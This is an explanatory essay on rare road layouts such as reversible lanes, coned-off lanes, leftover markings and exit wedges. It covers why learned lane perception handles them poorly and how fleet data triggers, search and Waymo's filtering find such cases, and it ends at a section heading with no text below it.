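# Rare road layouts in automated driving: what training data coverage achieves and where it stops

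## How a car works out its lane, and which road layouts are rare

Automated driving means using sensors and software to do some or all of a human driver's work. Part of that work is lane perception, which means working out where the lanes are, how they connect and which way traffic runs in them. Modern systems mostly do this with neural networks, large mathematical functions whose settings are learned from examples. The task is fairly easy on a motorway with fresh paint and three lanes going the same way. It is harder on layouts that are rare in the examples, such as a lane that changes direction at rush hour, a lane behind a row of cones, or a stretch where a road crew ground off the old lines but left marks that still look like lines. Manufacturers respond mainly by collecting or generating more examples of these layouts and training on them.

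### From a camera frame to a path

Each frame from a car's forward-facing camera is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. A neural network takes in this grid and detects the road markings. *DRIVE Labs* (Lin and Yang) describes MapNet, an older network of this kind from the chipmaker Nvidia. MapNet detects solid and dashed lines, road edges, the lines where a road enters or leaves an intersection, arrows, the word STOP, and poles. Post-processing turns its raw output into continuous curves, which then go to the functions that plan and control the car's movement. Where a solid and a dashed line run side by side, MapNet treats the pair as solid, because a mistake in that direction is safer.

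Painted lines are not enough to define a lane, because a car drives down the middle, where there is usually no paint, and the lines stop in most intersections. Wang, Li and colleagues therefore label the invisible centrelines in *OpenLane-V2*, a public dataset of 2,000 short road scenes. Each centreline is a list of points in space, [p₁, …, pₙ], ordered in the direction traffic must travel. A table (an adjacency matrix) records, for every pair of lanes, whether the end of one joins the start of the other. Further labels link each traffic light or sign to the lanes it controls, since a green light over the junction may apply to a different lane from the car's.

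The result is a small directed map of the surroundings. In OpenLane-V2 it reaches 50 metres ahead and behind and 25 metres to each side, and holds about 25 centrelines in an average frame. Most lanes have one predecessor or successor, but the number can reach seven at a complicated crossroads. Wang and colleagues score a predicted centreline by pairing its points, in order, with those of the true one and taking the largest gap in the best possible pairing. A line in the right place but pointing the wrong way scores very badly, because its start is paired with the far end of the true lane. This heavy penalty seems right, since a flipped centreline may send the car into oncoming traffic, whereas one that is 30 centimetres off is a nuisance.

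Some cars carry an HD map, a stored map of lanes, boundaries and rules that is accurate to centimetres and prepared before the drive. Others build a local map from their own sensors as they drive, which is called online map construction. Many systems mix the two.

The last stage, the planner, uses the lane map and the positions of other road users to choose a path, which is a series of positions for the car over the next few seconds. A controller then converts the path into steering, throttle and braking. If the planner treats the lane map as correct, errors in the map carry over into planning. For example, if the map shows an oncoming lane as running in the car's direction, the planner's rules allow a path into that lane.

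The design just described is modular, meaning that it has separate parts whose intermediate outputs an engineer can inspect. An end-to-end model maps the images straight to a path. (Lin and Yang use "end-to-end" more narrowly, for a network that needs little post-processing to produce its markings.) The training examples for an end-to-end model are typically recordings of human driving, which pair camera images with the path the person drove. Nobody has to label a cone or define a lane closure, because the recording already includes the driver's swerve around the cones. However, there may be no lane map to inspect when the car goes wrong, and no obvious place to add a rule such as "never enter a lane that runs against you". The two designs can overlap in practice, since a designer can train an end-to-end model to output lanes as well. Both need someone to supply examples of the rare layouts.

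### Labelled examples, and the three uses of data

A network of this sort contains millions of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training starts with an image x for which the right answer y, the label, is known. The network produces its own answer f(x), and a formula called the loss turns the gap between the two into a single number. The training program then nudges every weight slightly in whichever direction makes the loss smaller, moves on to the next batch of images, and repeats this a very large number of times. What it drives down is the average loss over all N training examples:

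(1/N) · Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

In this procedure, the network learns whatever regularities in the images helped to lower that average, without being given a rule about what a lane is.

The labels are somebody's judgement. *Datasets for Lane Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and Bringmann, 2025) reviews 20 public datasets, most of which use either polylines, which are chains of points along each line, or masks that mark every pixel of paint. In CULane, a set of 133,235 frames from Beijing, the labels include lines hidden by parked or passing cars, so the labels are partly estimates. The labels in another set, Llamas, were generated automatically from maps and laser scans, and some are wrong. A network trained on wrong labels will tend to reproduce the errors.

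Developers split their data into three sets. They use training data to adjust the model's weights. Validation data are not used to adjust the weights, but help developers choose between versions of the model and decide when to stop training. Developers hold back the test data until the end, then use them to estimate how well the finished model does on new images. TuSimple, a widely used benchmark, has 3,626 labelled clips for training, 358 images for validation and 2,728 for testing. CurveLanes, which focuses on bends, has 100,000 images for training, 20,000 for validation and 30,000 for testing.

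A test score only shows how well a system handles roads like those in the test data. All of TuSimple comes from American highways with two to four lanes in good weather, so an excellent score on it is little evidence of how a system will handle a street full of cones. Coverage is the extent to which training and test data contain the kinds of situation the car will meet. Public datasets have tended to extend coverage by adding night, rain, curves and crowded roads. Gamerdinger and colleagues give bridges and tunnels as the edge cases in one large Chinese dataset, but these are mild compared with the cases described below.

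### The layouts at issue

US states must adopt the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices for Streets and Highways* as their legal standard. Under the basic rules in FHWA's *Part 3 Markings* (2023), yellow lines separate traffic going in opposite directions and white lines separate traffic going the same way. A solid line discourages or forbids crossing, and a broken one permits it.

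This code is harder to apply to **reversible lanes**, which change direction by schedule or signal, typically to give commuters an extra lane into town in the morning and out of it in the evening. FHWA requires a broken double yellow line on each side of a reversible lane, because each of those lines is the centre line of the road for part of the day. The markings stay the same all day, so a car needs the schedule or signal to tell which line separates opposing traffic. A two-way left-turn lane looks similar, with one broken and one solid yellow line on each side, but it is only for left turns, by traffic from either direction.

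A lane that changes direction has a sign, an overhead signal, or both to show which way traffic may use it. *Chapter 4T. Lane-Use Control Signals* (2026), from California's transport department, Caltrans, sets out the federal rules as the state has adopted them. A downward green arrow means the lane is open in the driver's direction, a yellow X means it is about to close in that direction, and a red X means it is closed. A lane may never show green in both directions at once, and at each changeover the red X must stay on long enough for traffic to clear. The colours should be visible from 2,300 feet (about 700 metres).

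Some reversible lanes don't have these signals. Caltrans recommends them where more than one lane reverses or the pattern is otherwise complicated, and leaves it to an engineering study to determine whether fixed signs are enough elsewhere. Where the sign gives hours, a car needs both the sign and the time of day to tell whether it can use the lane. Signals used only for special events may be dark the rest of the time. FHWA's *MUTCD 11th Edition, Revision 1 Supplemental Summary of Changes*, which covers the later federal revision of March 2026, lists no technical correction to the reversible-lane rules. OpenLane-V2 labels which light controls which lane, but has no separate category for a red X or a downward green arrow.

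In 2019 Keen Security Lab, a research group at the Chinese company Tencent, published experiments in which markings on the road led a Tesla into what the lab's report calls the "reverse lane". This was an ordinary lane for oncoming traffic, not one whose direction changes, so "oncoming lane" is a clearer name.

**Contraflow** puts traffic on the side of the road normally used by the other direction. It can be routine or, at roadworks, temporary. FHWA's *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023) defines a counter-flow lane as one that runs against the normal flow for at least part of the day to serve the busier direction, usually behind flexible posts or a movable barrier. For roadworks, the manual's 2009 edition already listed the median crossover, where one carriageway's traffic crosses the central strip, among its standard freeway layouts. On a two-way road with one lane under repair, the two directions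 may take turns using the remaining lane.

**Coned-off lanes** are far more common, and their cones and painted lines give conflicting guidance. To close a lane, a crew lays a taper, a slanting row of cones or similar devices that moves traffic sideways. For roads at 45 mph or more, FHWA's *Part 6 Temporary Traffic Control* (2023) gives the taper's length as L = W × S, where W is the sideways shift in feet and S is the speed in miles per hour. Closing a 12-foot lane at 60 mph therefore takes a taper at least 720 feet long, running diagonally across painted lines that still go straight. Where traffic shifts sideways without merging, about half that length is enough.

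For shorter jobs, FHWA does not insist on removing permanent markings that conflict with the temporary path, but asks for devices that emphasise the correct path. Human drivers take it for granted that they should follow the cones over the paint. A network has to learn this from examples, even though following the paint was correct in a great many others. Nobody can list every case for it to learn from, since FHWA says that even its own typical layouts do not cover every conceivable work situation.

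**Leftover lines** come from repainting. When a road's lanes move, FHWA requires the road agency to remove confusing old markings, or make them unrecognisable, as soon as practicable. Until then, the agency may cover them with tape of about the same colour as the road. Grinding off the paint leaves scars that can reflect light much as paint does. Caltrans' *Chapter 5B. Provisions for Traffic Control Devices* (2026), which covers automated vehicles, identifies half-removed markings and scarring at roadworks as a particular concern, because a driving automation system can misread them and put the car in the wrong position.

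**The exit wedge**, or gore, is the triangle of road surface where an exit ramp splits from the motorway. Two heavy white lines start from a point and spread apart, one along each side. Like a lane, the wedge is a strip of asphalt between two solid lines, but it ends where the two roads physically separate. Chevrons painted inside the triangle make the difference clear, though the federal drawings mark them as optional. Caltrans advises agencies that want to accommodate automated vehicles to paint them to distinguish the wedge from a travel lane.

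**Forks and merges** are the least unusual layouts in this group. Every motorway has them, though they make up only a small part of most journeys. They are difficult because the car has to work out which lane leads where, even when the paint is clear. The cue can be a small change in the lane markings. An ordinary broken lane line has 10-foot dashes and 30-foot gaps. FHWA requires a wider line ahead of an exit that takes a whole lane, and recommends 3-foot dashes with 9-foot gaps. At some splits a single "option lane" leads both ways, so the correct lane map gives it two successors, and a system that allows only one will be wrong for the traffic that goes the other way.

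### Who is driving, and how the layout came about

A lane error matters more when nobody is there to correct it. FHWA defines a driving automation system as technology that automates some or all of the driving task "to assist or replace" the human operator, which covers both driver assistance and driverless operation. With driver assistance, a person remains responsible throughout and is supposed to take over when the car drifts towards a closed lane, though they may not be paying attention. In driverless operation, nobody in the car is responsible for taking over.

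A driverless system works only within its operating domain, which is the set of roads, times and conditions in which it may drive. An operator can use the domain to avoid some rare layouts, for instance by keeping cars off a street with a known reversible lane. This works much less well for temporary layouts, because a crew can put out cones overnight on any street in the domain. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has had to recall its software over closed lanes.

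All the layouts above are benign edge cases, rare situations that arise without anyone trying to mislead the car, such as when a road crew leaves half a line behind. A constructed input is a marking, object or light that somebody arranged on purpose to make the model err. A stray strip of white on the asphalt could be either. Benign cases occur at a rate set by roadworks, weather and local habit, so a fleet that drives long enough will record many of them. Someone constructing an input can instead search for the marking that the model handles worst, even if no road crew would ever produce it.

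How much can training data coverage of naturally occurring layouts improve lane perception, and does it also protect the car against markings made to mislead it?

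## Why learned lane perception does badly on rare layouts

### Training on an average

Because training drives down an average, each kind of situation counts in proportion to how often it appears. Suppose 3 clips in 10,000 show a lane closed by cones, and the model gets all 3 wrong. The average error splits into two parts:

average error = p · e_rare + (1 − p) · e_common

Here p is the rare clips' share of the data, 0.0003, and e_rare is the error rate on them, 100%. Their product, 0.03 percentage points, is the rare clips' contribution to the average error. If the model also errs on 2% of ordinary clips, its average error is about 2.03%. A developer could lower this to 2.00% by fixing every cone clip or by cutting the error on ordinary clips from 2% to 1.97%, but only the first change would keep the car out of the closed lane.

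This argument is somewhat weaker for large networks. A badly wrong answer usually produces a much larger loss than a slightly inaccurate one, and a network with millions of weights can often fit three odd clips along with the other 9,997. But it may do this by memorizing those three scenes, which helps little at a fourth closure that has barrels instead of cones.

Average test scores also hide failures. *LaWanle* (2026), a study of why leading end-to-end models fail at simple turns, reports that 10–16% of failed test drives ended at a turn, and that these accounted for only 8–12% of the lost score. A developer who looks only at the overall score has little reason to work on turns, even though they are common, and less reason to work on rare layouts such as reversible lanes.

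Roadworks show how small a share of driving data a rare layout can make up. Ghosh, Tamburo and colleagues (2024) report in *ROADWork Dataset* that only 19 driven sequences in nuScenes, a public dataset of about 1,000 scenes from Boston and Singapore, contain a work zone. They also found work zones in 0.4% of the images in BDD100K and 2.3% of those in Mapillary, two large image collections. They counted an image only if work-zone objects filled at least a tenth of it, so they will have missed distant work zones. Roadworks belong to what engineers call the long tail, the many situations that are each rare but together make up a lasting share of driving.

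### Filling gaps with what is usual

A camera sees only part of the road, because parked cars hide lines and the far side of a junction is often out of view. A network that must output a complete lane map has to guess the missing parts, and training favours the guesses that were most often right, such as lines that continue in parallel and traffic that keeps to the customary side. Map-building models are also biased towards symmetric roads, which matters for the attacks described later. These defaults help on most roads but produce wrong maps when the layout is unusual.

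A model can also fill the gap with its memory of a particular place. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found that 89.6% of the test scenes in NAVSIM, a standard benchmark for end-to-end driving, lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They trained each model twice, once on the standard data and once on data from separate districts, and compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. The standard version's training data often included the same place, recorded on another drive. On a driving score with a maximum of 100, the versions trained on separate districts scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower than the standard versions, while the difference for a baseline with no sensors was 1.5 points. For one model, DiffusionDrive, the difference was 6.9 points where a training drive had passed the spot and 0.7 points elsewhere.

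DiffusionDrive's lane maps are the most striking evidence that models memorise road layouts. Poh and colleagues scored the overlap between predicted and true centrelines from 0 to 1. The standard version of the model scored 0.324 on ground visible to its sensors and 0.354 on hidden ground, where it can't have got the lanes from the images. The version trained on districts separate from the test districts scored 0.129 and 0.097 respectively. A memorised layout becomes wrong when a crew moves the lanes, and a model that memorises strongly would probably keep predicting the old road, though Poh and colleagues did not test this.

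Researchers disagree about how much memory matters for planning. Löwens and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from the training data and found no drop for another model, DrivoR, on a benchmark with some scenes re-rendered from new viewpoints. When Poh and colleagues repeated the removal with two other models on the original recordings, they found a drop of about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point in the other cities. It is still unclear whether the effect persists when scenes are re-rendered.

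The problem has been known for longer in models that build maps. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) pointed out that when a model's training and test data cover the same places, it can succeed by recognising where it is and retrieving a stored map rather than building one. *AerialFusionMapNet* (2026), which adds aerial photographs to the car's sensor data, reported a mapping score of 87.2 out of 100 inside the area its training data covered and 54.0 outside it.

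Part of such a drop may come from unfamiliar road shapes rather than unfamiliar places. To separate the two, Hubbertz, Han and Meisen (2026), in *Failure Modes for Deep Learning-Based Online Mapping*, measure how far each test scene is from the nearest training scene, and how much its lines differ in shape from those of the most similar one. In nuScenes these quantities rise together, with a correlation of 0.72. Hubbertz and colleagues therefore match near and far scenes for shape and compute

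(M_far − M_near) / M_near

where M is the median error in the predicted lines. A model that had memorised nothing about places would score about zero. For shape, they take only the far scenes and measure how steeply the error climbs as the roads become less familiar.

The measure of shape is more relevant here because a new lane closure puts an unfamiliar layout in a familiar street. In their experiments, training sets with more varied and better balanced road shapes produced better maps, which supports collecting unusual layouts. But the measure is limited because it compares each line in both directions and keeps the better fit, so a street that had just switched direction would count as completely familiar.

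Models also learn a default side of the road. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes a driving policy trained in Singapore, where traffic keeps left, that then controlled four simulated vehicles in Boston. One drifted into the oncoming lane and hit another head-on after 3.6 seconds, and none reached its goal. After the policy had adapted to Boston, all four kept right and reached their goals. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) tested a switch from right-hand to left-hand traffic, using a planner trained only on data from Las Vegas, and the planner did worst in Singapore.

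Cities differ in more than which side of the road traffic uses. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) tested a model trained only on Boston data in three Singapore districts. The model's average distance from the human driver's path rose from 0.61 metres to between 1.06 and 1.32 metres. Its collision rate rose from 0.01% to 0.10% in one district and 0.51% in another. Traffic keeps left in both districts, so something else must account for the difference between them.

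A model need not have this bias. *TerraZero* (2026) describes a policy trained in simulation on maps of American cities, without human examples. In Singapore it scored 0.747 for realism, compared with 0.748 for a policy whose training maps included Singapore. It had apparently learned to follow the lanes in front of it, whichever side of the road they were on. But the simulator gave it a map of those lanes, which lane perception has to produce from sensor data. The result is therefore reassuring about the planner but much weaker evidence about lane perception.

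### When the paint does not contain the answer

Reversible lanes raise a different problem, because their markings stay the same while the direction of travel changes. Suppose two photographs of an empty reversible lane, one from the morning and one from the evening, are identical pixel for pixel, with the overhead signal out of frame. The correct label is "runs in the car's direction" for the morning image and "runs against it" for the evening image. A network's output depends only on its input, so it gives both images the same label and gets one wrong.

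More data doesn't help. Let q be the share of such images in which the lane runs in the car's direction, and let r be the probability the network gives to that answer. With the usual loss for a yes-or-no question, the average loss over these images is

−q · log r − (1 − q) · log(1 − r)

which is smallest when r = q. If q is 0.7, the best possible network outputs 70% for every one of these images. A planner that acts on the likelier answer is then wrong 30% of the time, which in this example means every evening. Ten times as many photographs would give a better estimate of the 70% and leave the 30% where it was.

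An end-to-end model can also fail by outputting a path that nobody drove. If its loss is the squared distance from the human driver's path, the single output that minimizes it for a given image is the average of the paths people drove there. Suppose half the drivers used the reversible lane and half stayed one lane to the right. With lanes 3.6 metres wide, the average path runs 1.8 metres from either group's, along the line between the lanes. Planners that output several candidate paths can avoid straddling the line, but they still need evidence for choosing among them.

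An oncoming car or a legible signal in a photograph can show which way a reversible lane is running. The sun also comes from a different side in the evening, so a network might learn to estimate the time of day from the angle of the shadows. It could then do well in tests but fail on an overcast day, or when the city reverses the lane for a football match. To solve the problem properly, developers have to supply the missing information about the lane's direction, for example by training on images in which the signal is readable or by giving the system the time of day and the lane's posted hours.

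Ghosh and colleagues show a similar case at roadworks, where a worker holds up a STOP sign and then switches it to SLOW. The car may now go, although the cones and the road have not changed. Reading the sign in time is hard. An existing text-reading model got 56.0% of the words on temporary road signs right, but only 13.2% on signs smaller in area than 32 by 32 pixels. When Ghosh and colleagues located the signs first and enlarged them, accuracy on the small signs rose to 34.5%. Covering such signs in the training data therefore helps only if the camera resolves the sign early enough for the car to act on it.

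### Missing labels and categories

Sometimes an image shows what the model needs to learn, but nobody has labelled it. Gamerdinger and colleagues reviewed 20 lane datasets and listed the road type, number of lanes, number of marking classes, weather and light for each. Their overview has no entry for work zones, reversible lanes or direction of travel. Ten of the 20 datasets contain only clear daytime driving.

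Their formula for a dataset's diversity makes the gap concrete:

(4 · E/7 + 4 · A/4 + 2 · L/24 + R) / 11

E is the number of weather and light conditions, up to 7, and A is the number of area types, up to 4. L is the largest number of lanes in view, and R is 1 for real recordings and 0 for synthetic ones. A dataset could get the maximum score without containing any cones. This is understandable because the review compares what the datasets record, but a developer who chose training data by this score would learn nothing about how well the data covers rare layouts.

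Video datasets that label every pixel have a similar gap. Pasupathi and Palanisamy (2026), in *Flexible multitask deep learning for lane-aware panoptic segmentation in autonomous driving*, note that these datasets put all lanes into a single "road" class. They made a new dataset with separate classes for the car's own lane and the lanes to its left and right. Their networks tended to confuse left with right, which they attribute to direction being a "bland feature", because one strip of asphalt looks much like another. When they penalised these confusions more heavily in the loss, the overlap between predicted and true lanes improved by 2.42%. Even these labels record only where a lane lies relative to the car, not which way its traffic runs.

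Work zones show how much labelled data can help. Ghosh and colleagues built the ROADWork dataset from 7,416 images collected in 18 US cities, and labelled 15 kinds of object, including drums, barriers and arrow boards. Many older datasets had labelled cones but not the other objects. The team tested two detectors that accept any category described in words, without training them on the new images. These detectors scored 2.9 and 4.2 on average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls with both missed objects and false alarms. An ordinary detector trained on ROADWork scored about 30. The detectors not trained on ROADWork may have lost some points because some categories had trade names such as "tubular marker", but a gap this wide suggests that labelling a few thousand well-chosen images improves detection a lot.

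A score of 30 is still poor, and the gain depended on location. Police cars and barriers look different from city to city. As Ghosh and colleagues added labelled images from more cities, their detector's average precision across all 18 cities rose by 7.4 points. They also tried methods that adapt a detector from one city to the others without new labels. On a more lenient version of the score, the adapted detector was 5.4 points worse on cones and 20.7 points worse on vertical panels than a detector trained with labels from every city.

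Once the car has found the cones, it must still work out where the open lane runs. Ghosh and colleagues recovered the path the camera car took through each of a set of work zones and trained a network to predict it from the images. The angular error was under half a degree for 75.3% of the predicted paths, an improvement of 8.1 percentage points. Each recovered path gives the network one safe way through but omits the directions of the neighbouring lanes, which the car would need if that way were blocked.

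### Misleading marks, and conditions that combine

A road can also contain extra lines that a detector may mistake for lane markings. *LanEvil* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 14 ordinary things that can mislead a lane detector, including tyre marks, strips of repaired asphalt, wet reflections, and the shadows of fences and railings. Sunlight through the gaps in a railing can throw bright lines on the road that look like paint. The researchers built 94 scenes in a driving simulator, trained detectors on 40,000 images without these disturbances, and tested them on matched scenes with and without them. The disturbances lowered accuracy by an average of 5.37 percentage points.

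The 2026 successor, LanEvil++, gives a fuller picture. In this benchmark, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, accuracy is the share of points along the true lines that the detector places within 20 pixels. The F1 score works on whole lines and penalises both missed lines and false ones. Averaged over seven detectors, the drops in percentage points were:

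| Disturbance | Drop in accuracy | Drop in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Road damage, repairs, tyre marks, guard rails | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Pedestrians and vehicles hiding the lines | 3.0 | 7.2 |
| Shadows | 7.2 | 12.8 |
| Reflections | 6.9 | 13.4 |

These averages cover five levels of severity. The mildest level cost 2.5 points of accuracy and the most severe 19.1.

Road damage has little effect in the table, but it did cause harm once the detector's output steered a car. Zhang and colleagues connected openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, to the simulator. In the road-damage scenes, openpilot strayed more than 0.285 metres sideways within 2.5 seconds in 92.31% of frames, and in one scene tyre marks led it into a wall. They give no matching figure for openpilot on clean roads, so the 92.31% is hard to interpret. LMDrive, a driving model that also processes language, strayed this far in 77.5%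 of tests with disturbances and 11.25% of tests without them. A small robot car on a tabletop road completed 32 of 40 runs on the plain surface and 9 of 40 with added shadows or surface damage.

None of this measures how a system whose training data covered these conditions would behave, because the detectors had trained only on clean images. A good part of one detector's trouble also came from the look of the simulated world rather than from shadows or tyre marks. After training on TuSimple's real highway images, it had an F1 score of 48.3 on the LanEvil++ test, which rose to 62.9 after further training on the benchmark's clean images.

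Rare conditions can also occur together. Ten conditions, each present or absent, such as night, rain, cones and leftover paint, give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. If each condition were present in 5% of clips and they were independent, a particular pair would appear in 1 clip in 400 and a particular set of three in 1 clip in 8,000. In practice conditions cluster, since road crews often work at night and reflections come with rain, so some combinations are more common than these figures and others are rarer. A fleet will keep meeting combinations that its data lack, and a later section explains how to estimate how often.

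Ten road conditions that can each be present or absent form 1,024 combinations. If a network trained on rain and on cones separately can handle cones in the rain, developers need examples of only the ten conditions, not every combination. Zhang and colleagues ran a small test of how conditions interact, using 100 images for each of six pairs of disturbances. For one detector, GANet, accuracy fell by an average of 7.5 points with one disturbance and 8.9 with two. Road damage and traffic together lowered it by 8.6 points, close to the sum of their separate effects (4.0 and 4.2). Shadows and reflections together lowered it by 9.2 points, slightly less than either did alone, though the single and paired disturbances were tested on different images.

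That result is mildly encouraging for coverage, because it gives no sign that errors grow sharply when disturbances combine. But all the disturbances in the test make lines harder to see or add false ones, without changing the correct lanes. When cones override paint or a signal reverses a lane, the correct lanes change. A network that learned from clear daytime scenes that cones override paint may not apply that rule when rain hides half the cones. Testing on ROADWork cannot settle this, since nearly all of its images come from daytime drives in good weather.

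## Finding and labelling rare layouts in fleet data

If a company has thousands of cars on the road, they have probably already driven through many of the layouts that public datasets lack. The company has to find these layouts among a huge amount of ordinary driving and then work out the right answer for each one. Developers do this in a loop that starts with a failure on the road and ends with a new version of the software.

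### From a failure to a new version

Suppose a car begins to pull into a reversible lane just after the lane has switched direction, and the driver grabs the wheel. An engineer reviews the recording and finds that the car's lane map still had the lane running in the car's direction. The loop has started only because the driver intervened. If the driver had been heading for the next lane, the map would have been just as wrong, but nobody would have noticed the error.

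The engineer then turns a description of the failure into a trigger, a small program that runs on every car and uses a rule or model to select which moments of driving to record and upload. For example, a trigger might record 20 seconds of video whenever the camera detects an overhead arrow or X. It would find reversible lanes with signals but miss those with only a fixed sign.

The cars run the trigger for a while and upload only the clips that match, because they can't send everything. In an October 2025 talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Tesla's head of AI, Elluswamy (2025), spoke of 500 years' worth of driving, more than the company could ever store. If a trigger is too narrow, the engineer usually has to rewrite it and wait until the cars encounter the layout again.

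People or models then sort the uploads and discard the false alarms, along with any real cases they fail to recognise. Labellers annotate the remaining clips, and some of their labels will be wrong. The developer retrains the model on the old data plus the new clips. Retraining can make the model worse at something else. For example, a model that has just trained on hundreds of closed lanes may start avoiding open ones.

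For this reason developers retest on old cases as well as new ones. Elluswamy described running the latest network through a year-old failure in a simulator, which generates video for all eight cameras as the car moves. In his example, the old version had passed too close to a pedestrian and the new one steered away earlier. Such a test only covers failures that are already in the database. It also depends on the simulator drawing the road correctly. The new version may drive where no camera went, and a false lane line there would make the test meaningless.

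### What makes a car record a clip

The simplest trigger is the driver's own action. Without analysing the road, a car can record whenever a person takes over from the system, brakes hard or steers hard. *Scaling curation for fleet data*, from Kognic, a company that sells data-labelling tools, gives these as typical triggers inside the vehicle. But people also take over because they have changed their mind about the route or dislike how the car is driving, so many of the clips show nothing unusual. The trigger also misses every error that the driver didn't notice or didn't need to correct.

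A car with an HD map can compare the stored lanes with the lanes it detects with its cameras, and record a clip when they differ. This is a natural way to find shifted lanes at roadworks, but it also produces clips wherever the map is out of date or the car has misjudged its own position. More seriously, a camera-based model that has memorised the old layout may keep detecting the old lanes after a crew has moved them, in which case the car records nothing.

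**Silent comparison**, often called shadow mode, needs no map. While a person drives, a model runs in the background with no control over the car, and the car compares the path the model would have taken with the path the person took. A simple version computes

d = the largest distance between the two paths over the next 3 seconds

and records the clip if d exceeds, say, 1 metre. That is well under a lane's width, so it would catch a model that wanted to enter the reversible lane while the driver stayed out of it. Elluswamy lists a comparison of this kind among Tesla's methods, along with explicit triggers and small neural networks that look for particular scenarios.

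Silent comparison tests only the path, however, so it can miss errors in lane perception. If the driver and the model both stay in the ordinary lane, d is near zero even if the model's lane map shows the closed lane as open. The comparison also treats the driver as correct, so it produces no clip when the driver follows leftover paint into the wrong lane and the model plans the same path. It is also of little use when the system is driving, because the car then follows the model's own path. A driverless taxi has no human driver to compare with, so its operator needs another way to spot bad driving.

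All of these work at the time of the drive. **Search** works afterwards, on clips the company has already stored. A neural network turns each clip into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that clips with similar content get similar lists. It can do the same for a phrase. The usual measure of similarity between two lists a and b is

a · b / (|a| |b|)

which is 1 when they point in the same direction. An engineer can type "cones across the left lane at night", or supply one example image, and get back the nearest clips within seconds.

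Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems to many carmakers, describes a searchable index of driving clips in *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026). The index stores embeddings for whole clips, single frames and individual objects. A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, also writes about 120 words on each clip and scores it for visibility, rarity and complexity. Engineers can then combine a text search with filters such as "night" or a minimum rarity score.

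Search would work well for cones and barriers, but I would expect it to struggle with reversible lanes.

An overhead arrow a few pixels wide may barely change the embedding of a whole frame, and a similarity search will then return morning and evening views of the same reversible lane as near-duplicates. Embeddings of individual objects help only if a detector has already found the arrow.

### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

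Two numbers describe how well a trigger works. Recall is the share of the true cases that it catches. Precision is the share of its uploads that are true cases. Suppose a fleet drives through 10 million clips' worth of road, of which 1,000 contain an active reversible lane. A trigger catches 80% of those, and wrongly fires on 0.1% of the rest:

- true clips uploaded: 0.8 × 1,000 = 800
- false alarms: 0.001 × 9,999,000 ≈ 10,000
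- precision: 800 / 10,800 ≈ 7.4%

A trigger that wrongly flags only one ordinary clip in a thousand still produces more than twelve false alarms for each real case it finds. At 30 seconds a clip, a reviewer would need about 90 hours to check all the flagged clips. An engineer could loosen the trigger to catch 95% of the cases, but if it then wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary clips, the fleet would upload about 101,000 clips and the review would take about 840 hours. Each of the 150 extra cases found would require about five more hours of review.

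Precision depends heavily on how common the layout is in the first place. If p is the share of clips that are true cases, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

When 1 clip in 100 in the pool is a true case, the original trigger's precision rises from 7.4% to 89%. Developers therefore filter in stages, first with a rule that needs little compute, then with a more compute-intensive model or a person.

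Recall is much harder to measure, because the 200 missed cases lie among almost 10 million clips that nobody looked at. A reviewer who sampled those at random would have to watch about 50,000 to find one. Permanent reversible lanes are easier to check, because engineers can have the cars record every pass through a few known lanes and count how many the trigger would have caught. That doesn't work for cones that a crew put out the night before. The missed cases are also unlikely to be random. A trigger that relies on detecting the signal will tend to miss it in glare, rain and darkness, which are the conditions where the model most needs examples.

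### Waymo's filter: 6.4 million miles to about 2,000

Developers rarely publish figures for their own filters, but Waymo did when it released a public dataset of rare situations. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) sorted logs from automated and manual driving into 11 categories, including construction, intersections, pedestrians, vehicles cutting in, and debris. For most categories, they wrote rules that run on labels Waymo's software had already generated, including the map and the positions and predicted movements of other road users. For the Spotlight category, they used Google's Gemini model to search for particular rare objects.

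In a case study on 6,391,012 miles of recent logs, the automated stage kept 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers then kept 30% of those, roughly 2,070 miles, or about 0.032% of the total. Xu and colleagues give the frequency as "less than 0.03%", which is slightly too low. ByteDance Seed's *UniUGP* (2025), a paper on driving models that uses the dataset, gives it as less than 0.003%, which is too low by a factor of ten.

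The 30% is the precision of the automated stage. The 0.03% measures how often Waymo's filter finds something that reviewers accept. Xu and colleagues don't report recall, so rare situations may be much more common than that. The construction rules cover uniformed people directing traffic, abnormal road surfaces, and route changes caused by closures. None of the listed rules mentions reversible lanes, contraflow or contradictory markings, though such clips could still get in through a broader category. Because the rules run on automatic labels, a rule that depends on the lane map may also miss a lane that Waymo's software misread.

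The finished dataset has 4,021 clips of 20 seconds, with 2,037 for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing. Some cities appear only in the test set, which makes it harder for a model to succeed by memorising locations.

Labelling takes three steps. First, a labeller watches the clip and picks the earliest frame in which the critical event is visible. A model then proposes up to 64 paths from that moment, software sorts them by the decision they represent, and the labeller chooses three from a shortlist of usually fewer than 12. Finally, trained raters score each path. They start at 10 and deduct 2 points for each problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for needless braking or inefficiency. They may deduct more when several problems occur together. A path must score at least 6 to count as safe and feasible.

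These labels suit the dataset's purpose of comparing whole driving models, but they contain little information about lanes. Raters score three paths and don't record which way the neighbouring lanes run. Under the basic deductions, a path through a closed but empty reversible lane would lose 2 points for illegality and score 8, unless the rater also judged it unsafe.

In Waymo's own test, fine-tuning a simple driving model on the clips raised its score only slightly, from 7.14 to 7.22 out of 10, and giving the model more cameras added another 0.08. A small gain is unsurprising with about 2,000 training clips spread over 11 categories, and it is weak evidence about the effect of a few thousand clips of a single layout.

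### When a clip counts only if the car reacts

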